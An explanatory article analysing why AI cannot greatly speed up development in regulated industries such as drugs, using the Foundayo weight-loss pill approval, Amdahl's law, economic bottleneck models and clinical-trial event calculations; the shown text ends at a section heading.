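# Non-computational limits on how much AI can speed up development in regulated industries

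## What limits the speed of regulated development besides computing?

In a regulated industry, a company may not sell or operate a new product until a public authority has accepted evidence about it. In the United States, such rules cover new medicines, nuclear reactors and airliners. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the thinking, designing and writing needed to develop these products. Someone must still test the product physically, get it approved, build it and find people willing to use it, and much of the time these steps take has little to do with computing.

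The time needed to check results limits some fields more than others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up formal subjects such as theoretical computer science first, and other sciences only as they find ways to check results faster. Medicine is near the slow end, since even a perfect drug candidate designed in seconds would still face years of clinical trials. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a mathematical model of human effort in AI-assisted work, leaves physical and waiting time out of its equations and treats it as additional time.

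### One pill, from the laboratory to the pharmacy

Foundayo is a daily weight-loss pill from the American drug company Eli Lilly, with the active ingredient orforglipron. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 1 April 2026 and called this its fastest approval of a new molecule since 2002. Foundayo is a useful example because the FDA added unusually little delay, which makes the other delays easier to see.

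**Design.** The FDA divides drug development into discovery, laboratory and animal testing, human trials, review, and monitoring after sale. During discovery the company makes almost all the decisions, but it has to wait for chemists to make compounds and for animal tests to show whether a dose is harmful. Before human trials begin, the company must file an Investigational New Drug application (IND). According to *Step 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research, the agency's reviewers then have 30 days to let the trial begin or put it on hold. An ethics board must also approve the trial plan. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) puts the average wait for that approval at between 50 and 138 days.

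Human testing of a drug usually has three phases. Phase I involves 20 to 100 people and lasts several months, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase II involves up to several hundred patients, lasts up to two years, and is meant to find the first signs that the drug works. Phase III involves 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years, and must confirm that the drug works. By FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs move on from Phase I, 33% from Phase II, and 25 to 30% from Phase III, so about six or seven of every 100 drugs that start Phase I pass all three.

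After each trial phase, the company decides whether to continue, but first it must wait for people to volunteer, take the drug and go through the months in which an effect appears. Treatment lasted 72 weeks in the two trials behind the approval of Foundayo, Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill. One of them enrolled more than 3,000 adults, according to Aleccia (2026) in *FDA grants speedy approval to Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill for obesity*. Whole phases tend to last longer than the treatment itself. Between 2011 and 2020, phases 1, 2 and 3 took about 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), by the health-data company IQVIA, lists enrolment and the gaps between trials among the causes of delay.

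FDA decides whether to approve a drug, and during the review its reviewers wait for the company's data and its answers to their questions. FDA's *NDA Approval* letter to Lilly says the application arrived on 20 January 2026, 71 days before approval. (FDA's announcement counts 50 days, from filing.) The approval came 294 days before the ordinary target date of 20 January 2027, through a priority programme that cut idle time and kept reviewers in constant contact with the company. Even an instant review would not have shortened the 72 weeks (504 days) of treatment.

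Building a factory takes years, but a drug company can start before regulators approve the drug. Eli Lilly did this with orforglipron, at its own risk, though it still has to wait for builders and equipment. According to Eli Lilly's *Lilly plans to build a new $6.5 billion facility* (2025), a Houston plant that will make orforglipron and other medicines should be running within five years, and building it will create about 4,000 construction jobs. Lilly expected to ship the first pills five days after approval, so the unfinished plant did not delay the launch, but it affects how many patients the company can supply around 2030. A nuclear reactor allows no such overlap, because it can't supply electricity until it is built.

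Doctors, insurers and patients now decide whether the pill gets used. Aleccia gave the price as $149 to $349 a month for people paying cash, and as little as $25 for some with insurance. Biology still limits the speed of treatment, because patients start on a low dose and spend at least 30 days at each level, so reaching the top dose takes at least 150 days. FDA also required Lilly to keep studying the drug. One study will track a rare thyroid cancer for at least 15 years, with a final report due in August 2043, so requiring that report before approval would have kept the pill out of pharmacies until the 2040s.

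### Permission first, or liability afterwards

Pre-market approval rules bar a company from selling or operating a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. These rules cover only some products. The FDA must approve new drugs, and generally the riskiest medical devices, such as mechanical heart valves, before sale. Makers of many medium-risk devices need only show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Cosmetics and dietary supplements go on sale without approval, and the agency steps in later if a product turns out to be unsafe. Most consumer software is treated in much the same way.

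If a product needs no approval, a firm can launch it as soon as it judges the product ready. Customers then bear the risk while evidence about the product builds up through use, and they can sue if they are injured. The threat of having to pay damages (liability) partly substitutes for a regulator.

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) describes how regulation can increase economic activity, which is a reason to doubt that approval is pure delay. Courts make mistakes, so firms cannot predict what a lawsuit will cost, and some never enter the market as a result. A regulator that examines risks beforehand can set a standard, and firms that meet it can then face smaller penalties or none. The model is theoretical and does not show whether the FDA or any other agency has the balance right. But it suggests that abolishing an approval step would save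 less time than the step takes, since some products might then never appear.

### The vocabulary of delay

Baking a cake illustrates the terms project planners use for this. Mixing the batter takes 15 minutes, baking 45, cooling 60 and spreading the icing 10, and each step must wait for the one before it. These steps form the critical path, which takes 130 minutes. Making the icing takes another 10 minutes, but the baker can do it at any point while the cake bakes and cools, so it has 95 minutes of slack. A mixer that saved 10 minutes on the batter would therefore finish the cake 10 minutes sooner, while a machine that made icing instantly would not change the finish time.

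Latency is the 130 minutes it takes to make one cake. Throughput is the number of cakes the kitchen makes in a day. The single oven is the bottleneck because it can bake only one cake every 45 minutes, however fast the baker mixes. A second oven raises throughput until the baker's 35 minutes of work per cake becomes the bottleneck, but each cake still takes 130 minutes. If one cake in four sinks, a better recipe can raise the success rate, which yields more good cakes from the same oven without shortening the time each one takes.

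For Foundayo, the 72 weeks of treatment and the review were on the critical path, but the Houston plant was not. The same distinctions help with claims about AI. IQVIA (2026) reported that drug development as a whole had become slower, and also that AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies had a 75% success rate in Phase I. Both can be true because a high success rate brings more drugs through the phase without bringing any one of them through sooner. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry set-up that ran 688 experiments in eight days, where a chemist might need half a day for each. Such systems increase throughput mainly by running many samples at once and never stopping, though each reaction may take as long as before.

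### Five kinds of limit

The waits in Foundayo's history fall into five kinds, and they respond to different remedies.

| Kind of limit | In Foundayo's case | What money can do | What intelligence can do | What a change of law can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed physical or biological speed | 72 weeks of treatment | Almost nothing | Find a different test that gives the answer sooner | Accept a shorter test, and less knowledge |
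| Number of observations needed for proof | More than 3,000 adults in one trial | Open more trial sites at once | Design better trials, or a drug with a larger effect | Decide how much proof is enough |
| Institutional decisions | Ethics boards, FDA review | Pay for more reviewers | Prepare and check documents faster | Set deadlines, merge or drop steps |
| Scarce materials and people | The Houston plant and its builders | A great deal, after a lag of years | Improve schedules, find substitutes | Ease permits and trade rules |
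| Public consent | Willingness to take the pill and pay for it | Lower the price | Make a product that people want more | Override objectors, for as long as voters allow it |

A trial can take a long time because it needs many observations or because the process it measures has a fixed speed, and people easily confuse the two. Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight senior researchers. One said that taking blood from 200 people takes a definite time, and another pointed to an experiment that measured an effect three months after treatment. More clinics could collect the 200 samples sooner, at least if there are enough volunteers, but more money wouldn't shorten the three months.

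The number of observations a trial needs depends heavily on how well the product works. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, because only a very large study can distinguish their small benefits from chance. If a drug's effect is half as large, its trial needs about four times as many people, other things equal. A more capable designer who found a much stronger drug would therefore shorten the trial without any change to the rules.

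Regulators' evidence requirements also limit speed. In February 2026 FDA's leaders announced that one pivotal trial (a large trial meant to settle whether a drug works) would generally be enough for approval, ending what they called the "two-trial dogma", as BioPharma Dive reported. *One and Done*, a briefing from the law firm Gibson Dunn, adds that Congress had allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, so the second trial was agency practice rather than a legal requirement. Dropping it does not always save time. If a company runs its two trials side by side, dropping one saves money and requires fewer volunteers, but development finishes sooner only if the dropped trial was the slower one or the two were competing for the same patients.

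Institutional decisions often consist mostly of waiting. Peer review of scientific papers, though different from product approval, provides a clear example. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which it took 17 weeks, though reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. A tool that halved those six hours would barely shorten the 17 weeks. The FDA's handling of Foundayo suggests that an agency can remove much of this waiting when it chooses to, but one priority case does not show that it could do so for every application.

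Public consent is the hardest of the five to schedule. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists public resistance, labour opposition and political backlash among the factors that could hold back even very capable AI. Professionals have to be willing as well. All eight of the Vienna team's experts rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. Eight people is a very small sample, but they agreed this closely on little else.

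### Amodei's list of limiting factors

Amodei's essay contains the best-known attempt to list the factors that limit what intelligence can achieve. He names five, using the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project may likewise gain little from more intelligence once something else has run short.

The *speed of the outside world* covers cells and animals that grow at their own rate, hardware that takes time to build, and experiments that must be done in sequence. It corresponds to fixed physical and biological speed, although he also includes communication with people, which belongs under institutional decisions. *Physical laws* are the absolute version of the same limit. The *need for data* corresponds to the number of observations. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator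 results to choose between them. *Intrinsic complexity* means that some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. It has no row in the table because it is a reason why so many observations are needed. If anyone could calculate what a new molecule does in a human body, regulators would have much less need for 3,000 volunteers.

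Amodei's category *constraints from humans* covers both institutional decisions and public consent. His examples are legal requirements on trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments, and he thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. It seems better to treat institutional decisions and public consent separately, because an agency can reorganise its reviews within a year or so, but a new procedure may not persuade a public that does not want the product. Amodei has no separate category for shortages of materials and people, though he mentions building hardware more than once.

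He thinks these limits are severe in the short run, but that intelligence will overcome most of them over time, for instance by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment or by helping to improve the trial system. He considers only physical laws permanent. His forecast of very fast progress in biology depends on this view.

Some readers think Amodei concedes too much to these limits. One reply in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* objects that, for most of his bottlenecks, nobody can be confident that there is no way to speed them up or get around them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* records a similar view, that advanced systems might solve their own deployment problems, which would make past adoption rates a poor guide. The reply has merit, and Amodei would probably grant most of it, but a way around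 a limit usually needs proof of its own. A cleverer analyst might find an early warning sign in the blood that made it unnecessary to wait until 2043 for the thyroid-cancer report. But to show that the sign predicts the cancer, researchers would first need patients who had gone on to develop it.

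## How much faster is a project when only some steps speed up?

When one part of a process gets faster, the unchanged parts take up a larger share of the total time. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to estimate how much extra processors could help, gives the overall speedup. If steps that took a fraction p of the original time become s times faster and the rest do not change, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s) times faster.

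Suppose a project takes ten months: nine of analysis and writing, then one in which a cell culture grows. An AI that works ten times faster than the staff cuts the nine months to 0.9, so the project takes 1.9 months and runs 5.3 times faster. An AI that works a hundred times faster cuts the total to 1.09 months, saving only another 0.8 months. The project can never run more than ten times faster, because the culture still takes a month to grow. Only time on the critical path counts towards p, the share of the project's time that AI can speed up.

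### A three-year project, worked through

Hebenstreit and colleagues use a version of the same rule for biomedical research:

total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

Their example is an imaginary 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of cognitive work, such as reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months of laboratory work. Nine months of the laboratory work can be sped up. The other three months are for biological processes, such as cells growing or a tumour developing, and stay fixed. The table gives the project's length in months.

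| | Laboratory work at normal speed | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at normal speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

In the fastest case, the cognitive work shrinks to 0.24 months and the compressible laboratory work to 0.36. Adding the three fixed months gives 3.6 months, so the project runs ten times faster. The fixed months' share of the project rises from 8% to 83%. If AI makes only the cognitive work a hundred times faster and the laboratory isn't automated, the project takes about a third of its original time.

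Once a project is down to 3.6 months, making the AI and robots infinitely fast would save another 0.6 months, while halving the three-month biological wait would save 1.5. The overall speedup also depends heavily on the length of that wait. If it were 72 weeks, the length of treatment in the Foundayo trials, the project would take about 50 months at normal speed and 17 with the fastest AI and robots, a speedup of less than three times.

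Hebenstreit and colleagues based the acceleration factors on a literature review, in which they found 20 reported speed-ups in 16 publications. Most were either less than 3-fold or much larger, above 10-fold for physical tasks and above 50-fold for cognitive ones. They used a factor of 2 for the gain laboratories could expect from the AI of 2025, and factors of 25 and 100, from the upper group, for much more advanced systems. Many of the large speed-ups are for a single narrow task. For example, one AI system wrote a Wikipedia-style article in eight minutes, while human editors say one takes them 10 to 40 hours.

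Estimates of the speed-up from a single system can also vary widely. A protein-engineering project that combined AI with automated testing took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual six to twelve. Its developers thought better planning could cut that to two months, and that in the best case, with the equipment running continuously, it would take one or two weeks. The speed-up is therefore somewhere between 1 and 50 times, depending partly on whether one counts shipping time.

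Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked their eight senior researchers to compare the factors with projects they had led. Those projects had lasted 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary one, with a similar share of cognitive work (73% against 67%). All seven who rated a hundredfold speed-up of experiment design thought it too high. Seven of the eight said the same about generating hypotheses, and seven of the eight thought a 25-fold speed-up too high for running experiments. They were less sceptical about paperwork. Four of seven found the hundredfold figure plausible for ethics approval, and four of eight for preparing manuscripts. With so few people, these counts are little more than anecdotes, and the survey dates from 2025. The doubts about hypotheses are probably more outdated than the doubts about laboratory work, since AI has improved faster at reasoning than at physical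 lab tasks.

The three fixed months are an assumption. Hebenstreit and colleagues left out the possibility of a simulation replacing a biological experiment because they considered such changes too hard to predict. Their formula therefore shows how fast research could go with existing methods, but not whether better methods might make the wait unnecessary.

### When the savings buy more work

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, asks how much more progress a research budget would buy if AI improved. He treats research as a large set of tasks, each done by people or by machines, which include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. How much AI helps then depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

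A number called theta (θ) represents the last of these. Progress in the model is proportional to an average of the output r of every task:

progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

With θ = 1 this is the ordinary average, and high output on one task can make up for low output on another. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic average, which low values dominate. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic average only rises from 1 to 2. Benjamin Jones (2026) put it as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Amdahl's law is also a harmonic average, of the speeds of a computer's parts.

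Wages account for about two-thirds of research spending in American and international statistics, so Jones puts the machines' share at one third. If those machines became infinitely productive and θ were −1, the rate of progress would rise 2.25 times. Amdahl's law, applied to a project in which a third of the time disappeared, would give 1.5. Jones gets a higher figure by letting the laboratory reallocate its budget. The machine tasks no longer limit progress, which speeds it up by a factor of 1.5. The third of the budget that paid for machines now pays for people, raising the total work people do by another factor of 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

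AI can't replace some machines, such as telescopes and centrifuges. If it covers only half of the machine tasks, each factor falls to 1.2 and progress rises 1.44-fold.

The gains become much larger when AI also takes over tasks that people do now. With infinitely productive machines and θ = −1, the multiple is one divided by the square of the share of original spending that went to the tasks people still do. Human tasks start at two-thirds of spending, so if AI takes over a quarter of them, that share falls to one half and the multiple is four.

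| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | What remains | Rate of progress, if machines are infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 1/2 | 4 times |
| 50% | 1/3 | 9 times |
| 90% | 1/15 | 225 times |

The number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In Jones's calculations, AI must do roughly half of the human tasks before a tenfold acceleration is possible, however good it is at them. Once it does 80%, machines need to become only about ten times more productive to achieve it.

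These multiples are only as reliable as the estimate of θ. Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields by examining how results varied with the people who contributed. They found it was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. But AI and laboratory equipment may not work together the way human colleagues do, and Jones adds less formal evidence. Statistical software does in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. Mistakes matter too, because an AI that gets 98% of the questions right does very well in an exam, but the other 2% may ruin a research project.

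The smaller multiples do not change much with θ. For example, 2.25 becomes 3.4 when θ is −0.5 and 1.8 when θ is −2. But 225 becomes 3,375 when θ is −0.5 and 58 when θ is −2, so it is best read as "very large".

All these multiples measure progress per dollar at a fixed budget, not calendar time. Dividing Foundayo's 72 weeks of treatment by 225, for example, would give an absurd result of just over two days. The extra factor of 1.5 also depends on money being able to buy more of whatever is slow. A laboratory can use its savings to hire more chemists, but not to shorten the 72 weeks of treatment. Jones expects very large gains in mathematics and software design, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development, where experiments make up much of the work. He also thinks progress would probably slow after an initial burst, because discoveries tend to get harder as a field advances.

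### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar mathematics to the American economy. They call the tasks that hold back output weak links. How much these tasks limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, every task is essential. Benjamin Jones's θ of −1 is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5. Charles Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3, which means that weak links limit output more.

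The gains are surprisingly small. Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise total output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely accounts for perhaps a third of the economy, and making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by 18%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes the same argument for general readers, with the example that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly but a person must still decide which one. In another of the essay's examples, as reported by the blog Conversable Economist, AI replaces half of all economic inputs and output rises by 19%. An elasticity of 0.2 gives that figure.

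These numbers are sensitive to the elasticity, just as Benjamin Jones's are to θ. Infinitely productive cognitive work raises output by 50% rather than 18% if the elasticity is 0.5, and more than triples it if the elasticity is 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. But they estimate that 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened if businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks, which fits Benjamin Jones's finding that breadth matters most. These estimates are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each decade, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT's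 answers implied, the minimum gap in improvement rates falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then simulated two futures. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, annual growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and people are 13% richer in 2060 than under the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite in the simulation before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a May 2026 talk with the same title as his essay, Charles Jones (2026) said an explosion could happen, "but slowly!", and presented an updated fast case in which growth reaches 13%.

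### Could fast automation remove the weak links?

The main objection is that AI may strengthen the links it already handles and also take over the weak ones, faster than any earlier technology has. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that research in the Jones and Tonetti model improves machines across all tasks in a set pattern, whereas real firms have a strong incentive to aim their research at whatever is holding them up. The model also doesn't treat digital workers separately, though their numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. Some of its parameters were estimated from decades of data and may change as AI makes research more efficient. Coey admits that suggesting such changes to the model is much easier than building one that includes them.

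The blog Bayesian Investor disagrees mainly about dates. It expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It thinks the Jones and Tonetti model would produce similar growth given the blog's assumptions, which seems right. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes once the last weak links are gone.

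In other theoretical work, the effect of bottlenecks also depends on how fast automation advances. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on how AI combines existing knowledge, describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the opposite case in AI research, where the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly. Those tasks then take up more and more of the cost of research and eventually set its pace.

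History partly supports the weak-links view. Desktop computers have about 100 million times more transistors than they did in the 1970s, but people are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Average incomes in the United States have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. But each of those inventions did a limited range of things, and somebody had to design a new machine for each new task. A system that learns new tasks by itself could change the rate of automation, and data that end in 2023 at the latest would hardly show it.

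The evidence for the objection is strong for desk work but much weaker for physical work. Bayesian Investor relies partly on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, and asserts that this trend will carry over to robots. It may, but robots need motors and hands, and factories to make them, and a trend in computer tasks doesn't show how quickly anyone can build those.

Regulated products face a further problem even if the robots arrive on time. In these growth models, a weak link is a task that people do slowly, but the slowest step in a drug's development may be a wait. Even if robots handed out the pills, drew the blood and filled in every form, the patients would still need 72 weeks of treatment. If AI took over every human task in Benjamin Jones's model and became infinitely good at it, progress per dollar would be unlimited, but with the same AI the 36-month project would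 still take three months. The growth models are a better guide when the slowest remaining step is work, and the formula of Hebenstreit and colleagues is better when it is a wait.

Coey's point about aiming research at the bottleneck applies to waits, because scientists can look for a measurement that gives the answer sooner. Finding one is different from automating the trial, and general-purpose robots wouldn't do it by themselves. Such limits also exist outside regulated industries. Bayesian Investor expects growth after 2030 to run into limits such as energy supply. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that even unlimited computing power would not make human labour unnecessary if an essential physical task were impossible to automate. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), even AI research may run short of data or of computing power for experiments.

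### Running many projects at once

A company can run thousands of copies of an AI model at the same time, and could use them to run more projects in parallel. It would then finish more projects in a given period, but each one would take just as long. If a hundred laboratories each run the 3.6-month project, they will have a hundred results after 3.6 months and none before.

Reports of faster research often confuse running more experiments in a given time with finishing each one sooner. The automated chemistry set-up that ran 688 experiments in eight days was about 40 times faster than a chemist, by an estimate that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite. That implies a chemist runs about two experiments in an eight-hour day, or one every four hours. The machine handled 16 samples at a time, so it ran 43 batches, each taking about four and a half hours if it never paused. Someone who needed the result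 of one particular experiment would have got it no sooner from the machine than from a chemist.

Running projects in parallel can still bring the first success sooner when most attempts fail. Suppose a drug candidate takes five years to develop and has a one in ten chance of working. A company that tried one candidate after another would need ten attempts on average, or 50 years. If it tried 50 at once, it would have a 99.5% chance of at least one success after five years. Patients would typically get a drug decades sooner, but adding more candidates could not shorten the wait to less than five years.

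The gain from running experiments in parallel disappears when each one depends on the result of the one before. If a team needs five rounds of a three-month experiment, and has to see each result before it can design the next round, the work takes 15 months however many laboratories it has. Better judgement could reduce the number of rounds. Parallel experiments would help only if the team could guess in advance which versions it would need.

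Running many projects at once can slow each of them down if they all need the same people. For example, an ethics board might receive 50 applications a year and have time to decide all 50. If AI helps researchers write twice as many, the board will have 50 undecided applications after one year, and the newest will wait about a year longer than it would have without AI.

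## Why do drug trials take years?

Part of a drug trial is spent waiting for patients' bodies to change, and the rest goes on contracts, recruitment and paperwork. *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models* (Cho, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 90,366 trials. Half of the Phase III trials lasted longer than 22.5 months. The average was 14.8 months for vaccines and 58.6 for cancer. Much of that difference is biological, because an infection shows up within weeks, while many cancer trials must track how long patients live.

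These figures generally stop at the last measurement of the main outcome, so they leave out preparation and most of the analysis. KMR Group's *Cycle Time Reduction Remains Elusive* (2015) measured the time from approval of the protocol (the trial's written plan) to the final report. The median Phase III trial took 42.9 months in 2012–14, up from 35.7 in 2005–07.

### From protocol to final report

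The work before the first patient enrols is almost all administrative. A hospital can't take part until it has agreed a budget with the company and an ethics board has approved the plan. Friends of Cancer Research's *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale* surveyed eight drug companies about their pivotal cancer trials between 2020 and 2025. The first American site opened a median of 124 days after the company settled the protocol. Opening three-quarters of the planned American sites took another 309 days, compared with 34 to 126 days in other regions. American sites took 93 days to enrol their first patient. The companies blamed long budget negotiations, repeated local reviews and overstretched sites.

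Older data suggest that much of this delay is avoidable. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* covers nine large heart trials that began between 2004 and 2012. The median site took 255 days to start up, but the fastest tenth took 106. Sites in the same trial follow the same protocol, so most of the gap probably comes from how hospitals and companies handled the approvals and contracts.

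Recruitment depends partly on administration, but also on how many people have the disease and are willing to join. Average enrolment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that cancer trials pushed the average up because they made up more of the total, even though they enrolled faster than before. In *Benchmarking Site Activation and Patient Enrollment* (2024), most studies enrolled more people than planned, in less time than expected, so companies seem to expect slow recruitment and plan for it.

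A small rectal cancer trial in Lebanon and Jordan shows how the time for the later steps adds up. The plan in *Short-course radiation followed by mFOLFOX-6 plus avelumab for locally-advanced rectal adenocarcinoma* allowed 18 months to enrol 44 patients. Each would have 16 weeks of treatment, and doctors would follow them for three years, so the last visit would come four and a half years after the trial began. The team then allowed two months to check and close the database, two for the main statistics and three for the report. Those last seven months are administrative, while the three-year follow-up is a biological limit, because doctors have to wait to see whether the cancer returns.

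The gaps between trials add more time. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said that 45% of the time from a Phase I trial to the application for approval is "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administration, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026). Eliminating all of it would make that stretch 1.8 times faster. The gaps between trials can explain only part of Makary's figure. In 2024, they took 17 months of a typical programme, according to an IQVIA announcement on Business Wire, or about 16% of the 8.9 years that clinical development took as a whole. If the 45% is right, the rest of the dead time must be inside the trials, in steps such as set-up and analysis.

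### How many events a trial needs

Follow-up often has no fixed length. Many Phase III trials compare how often something bad happens, such as a fracture or a heart attack, in people taking the drug and in a control group taking a placebo or an older treatment. The trial can end once enough of these events have happened. With two groups (or "arms") of equal size, the number needed is

d = 4(z_α/2 + z_β)² ÷ (ln HR)²

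- d is the number of events in both arms together.
- α is the risk of finding a difference when the drug does nothing. With the usual two-sided 5%, half of that risk is for a drug that falsely looks better and half for one that falsely looks worse. This makes z_α/2 equal to 1.96, the number of standard deviations beyond which 2.5% of a bell curve lies.
- β is the risk of missing a real effect. A trial with 90% power has a β of 10%, which makes z_β equal to 1.28.
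- HR, the hazard ratio, is the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate in the control arm. A drug that cuts the risk by 20% has a hazard ratio of 0.8.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

Statisticians call this Schoenfeld's formula. The general version in *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* divides by p(1 − p), where p is the share of people in one arm. When p is one half, p(1 − p) is 1/4, and dividing by it gives the 4.

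Suppose a company tests an osteoporosis drug on 10,000 women, half of them on placebo, and 2% of the placebo group break a bone each year. *Diabetes Mellitus and the Benefit of Antiresorptive Therapy on Fracture Risk* reports a similar rate in the Long-term Odanacatib Fracture Trial (LOFT), where women without diabetes in the placebo arm had 21.7 fractures outside the spine per 1,000 person-years.

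If the drug cuts the risk by 20%, the formula gives 844 events. *An approach to trial design and analysis* gives 845 for the same assumptions. The placebo arm has 100 fractures a year and the drug arm has 80, so the trial takes 4.7 years to reach 844. If the drug cuts the risk by half, the trial needs 88 events. The two arms together then have 150 fractures a year, so the trial takes seven months.

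The large number is needed to distinguish the drug's effect from chance. If the drug did nothing, each fracture would be equally likely to occur in either arm, so 844 fractures would split into 422 per arm, give or take about 15. A drug that prevents a fifth of fractures would shift the split to about 469 and 375, which is more than three times the usual variation and therefore hard to attribute to chance. With only 88 fractures, the same drug would produce a split of about 49 to 39, which often happens by chance.

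The number of fractures needed doesn't depend on how many women enroll, so a trial with twice as many women would reach 844 fractures in half the time. Enrolling very ill patients also helps, because more of them have the events the trial counts. In the heart-failure example in *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models*, a trial needs 1,548 deaths or hospital stays, nearly twice as many events as the osteoporosis trial. But about 54% of patients would have one during the trial, so fewer than 3,000 patients would be enough.

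The 4.7 years is an underestimate, partly because only a woman's first fracture counts. Allowing for that adds about two months. If 5% of the women also dropped out each year, the trial would take about 5.7 years. The calculation also assumes that all 10,000 women start on the same day and that the drug works fully from the first dose. If the drug's effect may change over time, statisticians can use a test that allows for this, but the one in *An approach to trial design and analysis* needs about 20% more events.

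### Do very effective drugs pass quickly?

Amodei, who blames slow trials largely on weak drugs, thinks that one which works really well could take about a year from start to finish. The formula supports him up to a point. Going from a 20% to a 50% reduction in risk cuts the number of events almost tenfold and the waiting time eightfold. (The second figure is smaller because a better drug also prevents some of the fractures that the trial is waiting to count.)

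But the time needed for recruitment and administration does not shrink with the number of events. The table includes this time, using the American set-up times from the cancer survey and the seven months of analysis from the rectal cancer trial. It assumes that the 10,000 women join at a steady rate over 16.3 months, the average enrolment time for 2025. The figures come from very different trials, so the totals are only illustrative.

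| Step, in months | Drug cuts risk by 20% | Drug cuts risk by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol to first open site | 4 | 4 |
| First open site to first patient | 3 | 3 |
| First patient to last event needed | 64 | 15 |
| Last event to final report | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 78 | 29 |

The better drug's trial finishes 2.7 times sooner, not eight times sooner. It would record the 88 fractures it needs before the last women had joined. A drug that prevented 90% of fractures would need only about eight fractures, too few for the formula to be reliable, and its trial would still take about 19 months. Set-up and reporting would take 14 of those months, so meeting Amodei's one-year timeline would depend more on speeding up administration than on improving the drug.

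Trials also take longer when the outcome they measure is rare. If it affected only 0.5% of the placebo group each year, roughly as hip fractures did in LOFT, a trial of a drug that halved the risk would still need 2.3 years of follow-up with all 10,000 women enrolled. The COVID-19 vaccine trials, Amodei's main example, were fast in large part because so many people were catching the virus.

A company also can't know in advance that its drug will halve the risk. If it plans for a 20% reduction, it can finish early only if it has scheduled interim analyses, in which an independent committee reviews the results so far and may stop the trial if the benefit is overwhelming. Some trials, such as Foundayo's, measure the result after a fixed period instead of counting events, so a stronger drug doesn't shorten them.

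### Looking for harms

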